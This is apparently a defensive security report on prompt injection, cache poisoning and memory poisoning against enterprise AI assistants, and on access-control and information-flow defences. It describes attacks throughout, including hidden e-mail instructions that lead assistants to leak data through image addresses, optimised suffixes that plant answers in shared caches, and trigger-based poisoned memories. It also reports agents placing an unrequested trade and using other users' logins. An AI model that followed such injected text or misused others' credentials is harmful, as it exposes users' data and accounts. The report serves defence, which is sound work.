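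In SearchLeak, retrieval supplied only the private data. The attacker wrote nothing to the store, so restricting who may add documents or checking who wrote the retrieved text would not have helped. SearchLeak shows that an assistant can receive a stranger's instructions through the question box even when the user is honest. The attack still depended on the assistant's compliance and on a channel for sending the data out, and that channel was much the same as in EchoLeak and the first ReLeak flaw.

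| Case | Way to write | What brought the text into the prompt | Why the model complied | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot | A shared document | A colleague's question on the same subject | A sentence claiming precedence or confidentiality | The colleague's answer, and decisions based on it |
| EchoLeak | An e-mail from anyone | A question on one of several personnel topics | Instructions addressed to a human reader | An image address, passed on by a Microsoft service |
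| SearchLeak | None needed | A click on a link | Copilot treated a search request as an instruction | An image address, passed on by Bing |
| GitLost | A public issue | The assignment of the issue | A request that seemed to come from an executive | A public comment |
| ReLeak | An e-mail from anyone | A normal request that included the e-mail | An instruction presented as a business requirement | An image address, a generated file or program code |

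In three of the five cases, an approved Microsoft service fetched an address for the attacker. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak chain in 2025 and SearchLeak by June 2026, but Punto Informatico says the ReLeak flaws were reported between 29 July and 20 August that year. Blocking the services one at a time evidently left others open. Varonis recommends checking every approved site for features that fetch user-supplied addresses.

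The example company would have to check more than addresses. The supplier built its assistant to send messages and enter payments, and a planted instruction can use those same functions.

### Fixes and signs of real attacks

Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak. Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company had a fix ready in April 2025 but postponed it when engineers found related flaws in May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's official severity as 9.3 out of 10 and adds that customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft made the change on its own servers. The dates for ReLeak imply that each fix took between 4 and 16 weeks.

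| Case | Status of the fix | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Fixed by June 2025 | Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected |
| SearchLeak | Fixed, according to Varonis | Varonis doesn't address the question |
| GitLost | Accounts conflict | The Next Web and Cross mention none, but neither rules it out |
| ReLeak | Fixed on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Cato was not aware of any affected customers |

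The Next Web reports that GitLost had no fix in code. GitHub had not added the documentation warning that Noma suggested, and did not reply to questions from *The Register*, a technology news site. Seven weeks after the disclosure, Cross wrote that GitHub had patched the flaw, but gave no source. GitHub may have acted in the meantime, but organisations that use the workflows should assume that it hasn't and restrict what each workflow can read.

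The statements about real attacks also vary in strength. Microsoft can search its own records for signs of a known attack, so its confirmation about EchoLeak is some evidence, although it is second-hand and doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. An outside firm that is "not aware" of victims has much less information. Victims are also unlikely to notice these attacks easily, since two of them require no click from the employee and EchoLeak's e-mail contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source. TechRadar's headline about ReLeak refers to hackers and a campaign, but the article describes security researchers and reports no evidence of real attacks.

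### What disclosures show about frequency

A disclosure like this is good evidence that an attack can work. The products were in commercial use with their normal defences, and Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws in Copilot were real. RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Ravia and Noma all succeeded with ordinary language, so a company shouldn't wait for signs of sophisticated embedding attacks before taking the risk seriously.

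Disclosures give almost no evidence of how often such attacks happen or how likely one is to succeed, because the firms publish the attempts that worked without counting those that didn't. The firms can also put far more effort into one target than most attackers would. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot works, the firm's co-founder told Fortune (2025). The AI agents used for ReLeak may have reduced the effort such a search takes, but the press accounts don't give the number of attempts.

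The firms also have products to sell. Ravia ends his report by recommending Aim's own protective software, and claims that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Others can check the technical findings, but the commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "complete compromise". The list of cases also doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, because researchers look for flaws in widely used products, and a flaw in a little-known assistant might never make the news.

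A company can get a more useful number from its own logs by counting the sessions in which the prompt contained both an outsider's text and a document that the outsider isn't allowed to read. If 120 of 2,000 sessions did, an attack that steals only what is already in the context, as EchoLeak did, could have worked in at most 6% of sessions. For an assistant that can start new searches or send messages by itself, the company should count every session that contained an outsider's text.

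## Checking everyone who wrote or will read the context

A filter that checks only the permissions of the person asking does not detect when a prompt combines an outsider's text with a document the outsider is not allowed to read. Two further rules cover this case. A document may enter the prompt only if everyone who will receive the output is allowed to read it. The assistant may perform an action only if everyone whose text influenced the action is allowed to perform it. Both rules can only remove permissions, so they have to be judged by the useful work they prevent as well as the attacks they stop.

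Suppose the landlord of the Leeds office e-mails a director of the example company to ask whether the company plans any changes there and when the two of them could talk. The director tells the assistant to draft a reply, and the assistant searches the company's files for material.

### Everyone who will read the reply

The first rule extends Arceo and Narsing's condition from one user to a group. If V contains the person asking and everyone who will receive the output, the system should return

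{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(v, d) = permit for every v ∈ V }

| Chunk | Director may read | Landlord may read | Enters the prompt if the software checks the director only | Enters the prompt if it checks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board minutes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Staff handbook | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the minutes are in the prompt, the draft could reveal to the landlord that the office closes in March, even without an attack. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the assistant can't use the handbook either, even though it may contain nothing more sensitive than the office's opening hours.

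Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose this rule in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* after describing an attack on a corporate e-mail assistant. The sender asks for a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest the day of the month with that number. The assistant embeds the recipient's request together with the message, so the sender's words affect what it retrieves even though the sender can't query it. The assistant drafts a reply proposing 7 May, the recipient sees an ordinary date and sends it, and the sender learns that the revenue is $7 million. In a second version, the attacker hides the instruction in a shared document and waits for a colleague to ask the assistant to improve the text. The paper's main text describes both attacks but gives no success rates.

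Bhatt and colleagues argue that existing defences only reduce the odds of such a leak. A filter on incoming text can't distinguish the sender's request for the revenue from the same request by the recipient's manager. A filter on outgoing text looks for sensitive content, and "7 May" doesn't look sensitive. It also has no information about what the person receiving the reply is allowed to read. The CaMeL design fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request before the model reads any untrusted text, but they argue that the attack doesn't change that sequence, because the user did ask the assistant to look things up and write a reply.

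The argument against filters is convincing, but the one against CaMeL is less so. CaMeL also records who may receive each value, and the paper claims, without testing it, that an attacker can defeat this by disguising the secret. If the software marks everything derived from the revenue report, whatever the wording, it would mark the date too.

When a document fails the check, an assistant that shows its drafts must ask for the user's explicit consent to use the document, and one that sends messages by itself must leave the document out. The request for consent has to name the document, because the draft alone may not show the user what it reveals. For example, if a draft reply to the landlord proposes a call on the 3rd, the director can't tell from the draft that the number stands for March. The director can make an informed decision if the software asks whether the reply may draw on the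 board minutes.

Outsiders are on few access lists, so for external mail the assistant could use little beyond public material, shared documents such as the lease, and the correspondence itself. The filter also has to run before or during the search, because so few chunks are permitted that filtering the results afterward would miss nearly all of them.

Microsoft has deployed a related rule for training in Copilot Tuning, which lets a company train a model further on its own documents. Because a model can reveal what it was trained on, a person may use it only if they may read every training document. The method looks for a set of people and a set of documents in which every person may read every document, and it prefers the sets with the most person-document pairs. If 500 employees may read the same 2,000 documents, there are 1,000,000 pairs. Adding 300 documents that only 40 of them may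 read would leave 40 users and 92,000 pairs. The deployment shows that the principle is practical for choosing training data, but it doesn't test the retrieval rule in an e-mail assistant.

### Everyone whose text influenced the action

The disclosure rule would not stop a payment, because a payment can be made without revealing any document. Suppose the landlord's e-mail also contains an instruction to pay an overdue service charge. The director is allowed to enter payments, so a check of only the director's permissions would let the payment through.

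Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, define privilege escalation for this situation. Let I be the set of principals whose information influenced an action a, and let P_t(u, a) mean that principal u has permission for it at time t. The action escalates privilege if

there is some u ∈ I for whom P_t(u, a) is false

The definition doesn't ask whether anyone's text was malicious. The software enforces it by intersecting permissions:

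Permitted(director) = {enter a payment, add a calendar entry}

Permitted(landlord) = {add a calendar entry}

Permitted(director and landlord) = {add a calendar entry}

The assistant can put the landlord's proposed call in the calendar but can't pay the service charge. It can add the call only because the company chose to let outsiders propose meetings. Adding another author to the context can reduce what the assistant is allowed to do but never expand it. The disclosure rule is needed for the reply because Conflux treats messages separately and its main guarantee doesn't cover them.

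The same text may be safe from one author and unsafe from another. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use this to show why a filter inside the model can't provide a guarantee. For example, two identical prompts could contain a payment instruction, written by the finance director in one and by a stranger in the other. A fixed rule based only on the words must treat both prompts alike, so it either allows the stranger's payment or refuses the finance director's. Telling them apart requires a record, kept outside the model, of who wrote each instruction.

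Conflux builds that record as the assistant works. When the assistant reads a document, Conflux adds the document's authors to the set, and everything the assistant writes inherits the whole set. Conflux also adds whoever wrote the values that determine the action, such as an account number. If any author is unknown, Conflux refuses every action the rule covers.

Copying is the hardest part, because a document's record must list everyone who wrote the sources it draws on. Otherwise somebody can remove a stranger from the record by pasting the stranger's text into a new file, as the director did by accident when he pasted the saleswoman's false figures into a planning document. Conflux assumes the record is complete and doesn't explain how ordinary office software would make it complete.

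Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no permitted action escalates privilege if five conditions hold. Every action must go through the check, the record must include every influence, the software must apply the rule correctly, the permissions must still be current when the checked action takes place, and the set of authors must be known and not empty. The proof depends most on the second condition. It fails in their example of an attacker who controls a mail gateway and influences the result by delivering one honest message and suppressing another, without writing any of the prompt.

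A retriever could fail in the same way. If a planted passage pushes the handbook out of the top k and a later filter removes the passage without replacing it, the attacker has changed the context but doesn't appear among its authors. Filtering before the search would avoid this.

The paper does not measure an attack rate or task-completion rate for a working assistant. Its runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with injected instructions, only read data and never attempted an action. The closest substitute is 351 symbolic cases, of which 208 are legitimate tasks that should succeed, 48 are vulnerable to escalation, and 95 should be blocked.

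| Whose permissions the software checks | Average number of people checked | Legitimate tasks completed | Vulnerable cases that led to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the text | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did write it | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

These cases involve no language model, so the zeros show that the rule is consistent with its definition, not that a real assistant using it would be safe. The difference between the last two rows is more useful. A list of people who can edit a folder is enough to apply only the middle rule, which blocked 35 legitimate tasks, while the last rule used reliable authorship records and blocked none.

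Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also wrote a program that lets an imaginary model propose any action its interface accepts, then searches all the resulting sequences up to a limit. It found no violations in five small configurations. Such a search is a good way to find mistakes in a design, but the result doesn't extend to larger systems or to the code that implements them.

### Policies about paths

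*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) defines escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. An unrequested calendar entry is therefore escalation even if everyone involved is allowed to create one, while a payment the director requested is not, even if the landlord's e-mail supplied the details. Conflux would classify the payment as escalation but not the calendar entry.

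No program can determine the minimum set of actions in advance, so the SEAgent system uses general policies instead. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply regardless of what individual users prefer. Administrators label each tool by what it does and how sensitive it is, and each database by whether its content is trusted. During a request, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, models, databases and tools. If a path in the graph matches a policy, SEAgent blocks the action or asks the user. One policy blocks every path from an untrusted database to any tool labeled above low sensitivity.

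In tests where poisoned text reached the model through retrieval, an unprotected assistant carried out 50–80% of the attacks, depending on the kind of harm, and SEAgent carried out none. On AgentDojo, SEAgent cut the overall rate from 39.1% to zero. These results depend on correct tool labels, which a language model assigned and people checked.

They measured ordinary usefulness on API-Bank, a different benchmark that contains no attacks. With requests combined into a single turn, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected assistant on tasks with one tool or at least three, but fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks with two. With its memory component turned on, the two-tool figure fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "no noticeable degradation". Since the benchmarks differ, the results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the policies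 would block.

Labelling a whole database is too coarse for the example company, because its index includes incoming e-mail. The entire database would count as untrusted, so retrieving the staff handbook would block a payment just as retrieving the landlord's message would. The company could keep outside mail in a separate database. It should also change SEAgent's default, which allows any action that matches no policy.

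### Labels that combine

Information-flow control handles both rules by attaching labels to data and calculating the label of anything derived from that data. A confidentiality label lists who is allowed to read an item. When the software combines two items, it takes the intersection of their lists, because only people allowed to read both items may read the result. An integrity label lists who might have written an item. For these labels the software takes the union, because anyone who contributed to either item might have influenced the result. Many systems simplify integrity to trusted or untrusted, and a combination is trusted only if all its parts are.

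The table follows the labels of the director's prompt as the software adds text to it.

| Text added | Who may read it | Trusted? | Who may read the whole prompt | Is the whole prompt trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's request | Anyone | Yes | Anyone | Yes |
| Landlord's e-mail | Director, landlord | No | Director, landlord | No |
| Lease | Director, company secretary, landlord | Yes | Director, landlord | No |
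| Board minutes | Director, company secretary | Yes | Director | No |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for each kind of label. The first allows information to be sent only if every recipient may read it, and the second allows an action with consequences only if the text that led to it is trusted. After the third row, a reply to the landlord would satisfy the first policy but not the second, and after the fourth row it would satisfy neither.

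One untrusted chunk can therefore restrict an entire session. The software can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. The conversation history then carries that label into every later turn. Suppose 5% of retrieved chunks come from outsiders, the retriever returns five per question, and the chunks are independent. After ten questions, the chance that the session is still trusted is

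0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

In 92% of such sessions, the director could no longer enter a payment, even one unrelated to the outside text.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text that would lower the prompt's trust level or restrict who may read it, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model can read the text but has no tools.

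For the landlord's e-mail, the planning model receives only the director's request. It has the quarantined model draft an answer from the variables containing the e-mail and the lease, then sends the draft to the landlord without reading it. Any payment instruction in the e-mail reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make payments. The company can require that only trusted text determine the tool and recipient, while letting the message body depend on untrusted text. If the draft also draws on the board minutes, its label lists the director as the only permitted reader, and the software won't send it to the landlord.

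When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, the software can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries at most one bit of information. Companies should use this exception sparingly, because even a harmless-looking answer such as a day of the month has 31 possible values, enough to convey which of 12 months the office will close in. The software should keep the confidentiality label even when it accepts a short answer as safe enough for choosing an action.

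Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when they enforced suitable policies. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, both OpenAI models from 2024. The basic planner appears to have run under the same policies, so these gains don't show how enforcement changes the number of tasks completed compared with no enforcement. With the policies off, hiding and inspecting text reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

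FIDES tracks direct flows of data, but someone who can observe the assistant's actions may still learn information from them. If the assistant accepts a meeting only when the minutes mention a closure, the acceptance reveals the closure without containing any text from the minutes.

### The cost in completed tasks

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem by checking a complete plan before any tool runs. For each request, a model writes the plan once, in a small language with explicit conditions and loops. The software then calculates the labels of every step. If a step runs only when a condition holds, it also inherits the labels of the data in that condition, so the meeting acceptance would carry the restrictions on the minutes. If any tool call breaks a policy, the software rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it. Results that the assistant saves for later requests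 keep their labels, and the planning model receives only a description of those results.

The researchers tested SPA with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on versions of those tasks spread over several requests.

| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them | Attacks that succeeded without label checks | Attacks that succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
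| One request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the first test, label checks stopped four attacks out of 949 that would otherwise have succeeded, and reduced completed tasks from 51 to 27, counting each task once. The checks stopped so few because most of the attacks tried to change what the assistant did, which writing the plan in advance already prevents. Labels protect against a different attack, in which the plan is correct but an outsider supplies a false value for it.

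Ji and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. A guest had added text to that message to substitute another ID, so the assistant followed the correct steps for the wrong person. A false bank account in an invoice would work the same way. Because SPA's benchmark rarely tests for such attacks, the results measure the drawbacks of the label checks much better than their benefits.

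Much of the burden comes from requiring trusted input for tasks that need outside information. Girrens and Wang suggest separate trust requirements for each argument of a tool, and explicit checks that can raise a value's trust level. For payments, the software could compare the account number in an invoice with the one the finance department has on file. If they match, the assistant can proceed with the stored number. If they differ, someone has to investigate, which the company should want anyway.

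Doing tasks in the right order can also reduce how much these checks restrict the assistant. If the director asks the assistant to pay an approved bill and summarise the landlord's e-mail, it can make the payment before it reads the e-mail. Conflux includes a method for planning this order, though only for small formal models. Reordering doesn't help when the action depends on the outsider's text. Clearing the prompt after each request, as SEAgent does, prevents one message from restricting the rest of the day's work, but anything the assistant brings back later must keep its label.

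### Missing labels and unmeasured influence

All these systems depend on labels that many companies don't have. An access list shows who may read a file now, but not who wrote each paragraph. Version histories could identify who wrote some documents, and authenticated e-mail could identify some senders, but pasted text and old files will leave gaps. Treating unlabelled chunks as untrusted is safe but blocks more work, and people will be tempted to fix this by relabelling them as trusted. SEAgent's two false alarms on API-Bank came from tasks that consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an outsider could then add text that the policy no longer restricts.

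Even perfect labels can't show which text the model used. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt require a record of every real influence, and the only simple way to provide one is to count everything the model read as an influence. Costa and colleagues cite a more precise method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer can't copy anything from the omitted messages, but an attacker might still influence it by affecting which messages are omitted, because that choice depended on the full set.

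Letting a language model decide how a policy applies creates a different weakness. IsolateGPT runs tools in separate compartments, and a central model plans the work and assigns tasks to them. When Ji and colleagues gave that central model poisoned text, 43–55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm. A policy written into a prompt has the same problem, because the text it is supposed to control can contain instructions that contradict it. The final decision should therefore come from ordinary code that compares labels. Models can still help write plans or suggest labels, if somebody checks the labels before the system relies on them.

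### Asking the user to approve

User approval can allow some of the work that strict rules block, but people get used to clicking "yes". Costa and colleagues warn of this fatigue and of attackers who word requests so that users will accept them. If the software asked before every action in an untrusted session, the director in the 92% example would be asked constantly. In the log example from the previous section, only 6% of sessions combined an outsider's text with a document the outsider may not read. Asking only in those sessions, and only when the assistant is about to send or do something, would make each question more noticeable.

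Ordinary code should write the question, since a model that has read the landlord's e-mail might repeat the landlord's description of the action. The question should show the exact recipient, the documents used, and any value that came from outside, such as a bank account number. SEAgent also lets the user allow the same pattern permanently. The company should remove that option for payments and confidential documents, because one careless click would disable the check for every later message that fits the pattern.

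The company must also decide who can give consent. Bhatt and colleagues describe the recipient as controlling their own sensitive information, but the board minutes belong to the company. A director's right to read them doesn't include sending them to the landlord. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt keep consent separate from permission, so a user can't approve an action that the access rules forbid. Under a similar rule for disclosure, the director could approve using the handbook's opening hours in the reply, but only someone with authority to make the minutes public could approve releasing them.

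## Separating users in shared caches and memories

After a director approves a reply, the assistant may store it and reuse it for another user. Many systems cache answers to save money and remember facts from conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Both stores contain material derived from documents, often without the documents' access permissions. Filtering the document search doesn't protect this material, because the system can find a stored answer without searching the documents.

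### An answer that skips the filter

A semantic cache stores each answer together with the embedding of the question that produced it. When a new question q arrives, the software compares it with the stored questions and reuses the answer to an old question qᵢ if

sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ

where τ is a similarity threshold.

Suppose a director asks about office closures, and the encoder maps the question to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The filter correctly permits the staff handbook and the board minutes, the model answers that the Leeds office closes in March, and the software caches the answer. The contractor then asks the question that maps to (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity between the two questions is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so with τ at 0.95 the software gives the contractor the director's answer. The document filter doesn't run for the contractor's request, so its log shows no violation.

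Raising τ to 0.97 would prevent this match, but it would also exclude many of the legitimate rewordings that the cache is meant to match. The contractor could still try several wordings until one was close enough. Even a cache that accepted only identical questions would leak the minutes if both people typed the same words.

### Why keys collide

Ordinary caches look up entries with a hash, a short code computed from the input. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one character of the input changes the whole code unpredictably. This avalanche effect makes it hard to construct two inputs with the same code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that a semantic cache needs the opposite property, because similar questions must share a key for the cache to recognise rewordings. An attacker can therefore look for a text with a different meaning whose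 embedding lies close to that of the victim's question.

They also derive a minimum rate of mistakes. If a cached answer is right for a share c of all questions and the cache returns it for a share h, then

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − c/h

An answer that is right for 1% of questions but returned for 2% must be wrong at least half the times it is returned. If h is smaller than c, the bound is negative and is consistent with any error rate. The formula shows that loose thresholds cause errors, but the evidence against stricter ones comes from experiments.

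### Planting an answer for somebody else

CacheAttack, which Zhang and colleagues built, starts with a prompt that contains malicious instructions. A search program adds a suffix and changes its tokens until the prompt's embedding is close to that of a question the victim may ask, while keeping perplexity low to get past input filters. The attacker sends the finished prompt to the assistant, and the software caches the model's answer. When the victim asks the chosen question, the cache returns the answer to the attacker's prompt.

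The attacker can't edit the cache and doesn't know its encoder or threshold, so they search for candidates using a substitute encoder. To check whether a candidate worked, they ask the victim's question and time the reply, since a cached answer arrives sooner. One version of the attack tests every candidate on the real system and must wait for old entries to expire between attempts. The other tests candidates on the substitute and uses the real system only to confirm promising ones.

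The table shows how often a victim's question matched the planted entry. The second system caches some of the model's intermediate calculations instead of finished answers.

| System | Every candidate tested on the real system | Candidates tested on a substitute first |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Cache of intermediate calculations | 85.8% | 80.4% |
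| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 88.3% | 86.7% |

On the first two systems, 77–83% of the victims' questions got answers with the injected behaviour. The sample was 50 questions from Natural Questions, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

The victims also asked the exact questions the attacker had optimised the suffixes for. A real attacker has to guess the question, and the test doesn't show how much the hit rate falls when the victim words it differently. In a busy cache, a legitimate entry for a common question might also be closer to the victim's question than the planted one.

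The attack transferred between encoders much better than planted passages do. With four small open encoders, the hit rate was 92.1–94.0% when the attacker and the cache used the same encoder and 49.8–86.9% when they used different ones. A likely reason for the better transfer is that a cache entry only has to pass a threshold, while a planted passage has to outrank all the legitimate text.

The damage can be greater if the software caches tool calls. In a test on a system that does, the attack reduced the share of tasks for which the agent chose the right tool from 93.2% to 8.7%. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a trading agent. The attacker got the cache to store a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a victim then asked a harmless question about market news, the cache returned that response and the agent placed the order from the victim's account.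 The example company's assistant can enter payments, so the supplier should cache only text and have the assistant make a new decision for each action.

### False answers and leaked answers

In CacheAttack, the attacker writes an entry and the victim reads it. The leak about the Leeds office goes in the opposite direction, since the director writes the entry and the contractor reads it. Zhang and colleagues measured only the CacheAttack case. The leak requires no optimised suffix, because an ordinary question on the right subject is enough, and it can happen without any bad intent.

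One of three defences tested or discussed against false answers adds a secret string of five random tokens to every prompt before embedding it, so that the attacker's substitute no longer matches the real system. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points and left it above 60%. It doesn't prevent leaked answers, because the director's and the contractor's questions receive the same string and stay close together. Another defence refuses to cache prompts with high perplexity, but the attack already optimises for low perplexity.

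The third defence gives every user a separate cache. It stops both failures between users, but the model has to answer more questions. The paper describes this drawback without measuring it. Suppose 1,000 employees each ask once how much holiday they get. A shared cache calls the model once and answers the other 999 from storage. With separate caches, the model has to answer all 1,000. If the company instead had five groups of employees, each with identical permissions and one shared cache, the caches would still answer 995 questions from storage.

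| | False answer served to a victim | Victim's answer served to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the software to store the entry | The attacker | The victim |
| Skill needed | An optimised suffix | An ordinary question |
| Secret string | Weakens the attack | No effect |
| One cache per permission group | Stops attackers outside the group | Stops leaks to people with fewer permissions |
| One cache per user | Stops it | Stops it |

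Response times can also hint at what other users have asked, unless their caches are separate. If only the question about Leeds gets an instant reply, the contractor can guess that somebody has asked about it recently.

### Memories in one pool

An assistant with long-term memory extracts facts from conversations, embeds them and retrieves them in later sessions. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, software that developers add to their own assistants, keeps all users' memories in the same physical store and filters each search by user.

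MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues, examined what happens without such a filter. As Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a search of the pooled store returned other users' entries. Any one of three measures blocked this path in experiments with invented users:

- a separate partition of the store for each user
- a filter on the owner's name during the search
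- a check of the owner on whatever the search returns, before it enters the prompt

The survey gives no leakage rates, but the result resembles Arceo and Narsing's for documents. The measures fail in different circumstances, so there is reason to use more than one. A filter protects only the searches that include it. AgentMemory, another memory program, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). A later bug report described a shared search function that did not filter by agent. A final check of who owns each returned entry would catch such an omission if ownership is recorded correctly.

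*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes how facts extracted from a user's message can lose their owner. A user, Alice, told an assistant about a meeting. The software stored her message under her name, then had a language model extract the facts from it. The extraction ran as a background task with no user attached, so it stored the facts with an empty owner field, which made them belong to the whole system. Anyone could then retrieve the time and place of Alice's meeting, although her original message stayed private. The developers fixed this with one line of code that copies the owner from the original message to the extracted facts.

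### Planting a memory by asking a question

Earlier, the contractor could only ask questions and read answers. With a shared memory, the contractor can also write to it by asking a question, because the assistant may store the exchange and retrieve it for another user. A rule about who may add documents doesn't cover this.

MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, relies on this. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that lead the agent to produce and store a false chain of reasoning. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record as an example of how to proceed. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites success rates of about 98% for getting such records into memory and 76–99% for the attack. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker needs separate text for every target question and that the attack works only if the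 agent stores what users say without much selection. Many current systems instead summarise conversations and discard most of the wording.

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive this step. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase and writes a sentence that ties it to a false claim, so that the software stores the two together. An optimisation program makes the trigger resemble a name, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise. It also gives texts containing the trigger embeddings that are close to each other and far from those of ordinary text. The software then doesn't retrieve the false memory until a question or document contains the trigger. The attack's highest success rate across their tests was 95%.

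Wang and colleagues consider workplace assistants in Slack and Discord a realistic target, since one assistant may serve a whole channel and build up a memory shared by all its members. Any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can then influence what the assistant tells the others. Giving each user a separate memory keeps one planted memory from reaching everybody, but it doesn't make planting impossible, because a user's own assistant may also read a hostile e-mail or web page and remember its contents.

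Signing entries can help identify where they came from. In Sharma's design, a trusted server adds a cryptographic signature to every memory, and the retriever ignores entries without one. This reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop a legitimate user from adding malicious entries, because the server signs those too.

Against such users, the software retrieves m candidate memories and answers the question n times, each time with a random k of them. A second model judges the answers, and the majority verdict decides. The chance that a sample contains none of t planted entries is

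C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With one planted entry among 20 candidates and five in each sample, this is 15/20, or 75%. Even if every sample containing the planted entry gives a bad answer, the attacker wins the majority of five attempts at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured 8.0%. In a test where the attacker planted the memory through questions alone, the design reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

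But the same formula gives 68% for three planted entries among the 20, so the guarantee depends on limiting how many memories one person can create. The assistant also has to write five answers to every question.

### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause errors even if every user is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that they mean the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. A later user, who means the calendar year, asks the same question and gets the wrong number, with no sign that anything has changed.

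Researchers tested agents based on GPT-4o with conventions that were reasonable for one user and wrong for others. A convention changed the result in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two hospital databases and 57.4% in a simulated Slack workspace. These figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the conventions by hand and paired each with related tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly.

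Using a language model to remove personal conventions before storage lowered the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on the second hospital database. The hospital agent also stores program code from earlier answers, and a convention such as rounding costs can remain in that code. A permission check wouldn't help, because all the users are allowed to read the stored record, even though it is valid only for the person who made it.

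Labelling a memory with its owner does not always stop an agent from applying it to another user. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents saw other users' preferences with the owners' names and an explanation that these were only weak hints. Some agents still followed them, such as another user's preference for a hot drink or a business-class flight.

### Other people's passwords

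So, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Whose Credential Is It?* that labels work better for credentials. They put 763 past logins from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, into one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the top five memories retrieved included another user's login. This rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of storing and searching the logins, and only separating the store by user brought it to zero.

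The agents seldom used these logins when the software retrieved memories in the normal way. One model acted in another person's account in none or three of 60 runs, depending on the wording, and another did so in none of 30. The researchers then created a harder case, in which the user's own login was missing and the memory presented one other person's login as the user's. Seven models each used that login in 28–33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4–15 of those runs. Putting the user's own login next to the wrong one almost eliminated the mistake.

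Naming the owner in the sentence was nearly as effective. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the owner was named, misuse fell from 92 runs to 1. A tag at the end of the line was less reliable, and two of the seven models still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs each. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the login service and not from a model's summary.

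So and colleagues regard the wording as a second barrier behind access control. They count harm only when an account changes, which leaves out cases where the assistant reveals a password in an answer. A company should keep passwords out of shared memory. Checking whether the task succeeded is also a poor security test, since 29 runs in the study passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account.

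### A record for every stored item

The company can treat cached answers, memories and summaries in the same way by storing a short record with each one. For the director's answer about office closures, it could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The director, as identified by the login service |
| Sources | The board minutes and the staff handbook, with version numbers |
| Permitted readers | The directors and the company secretary |
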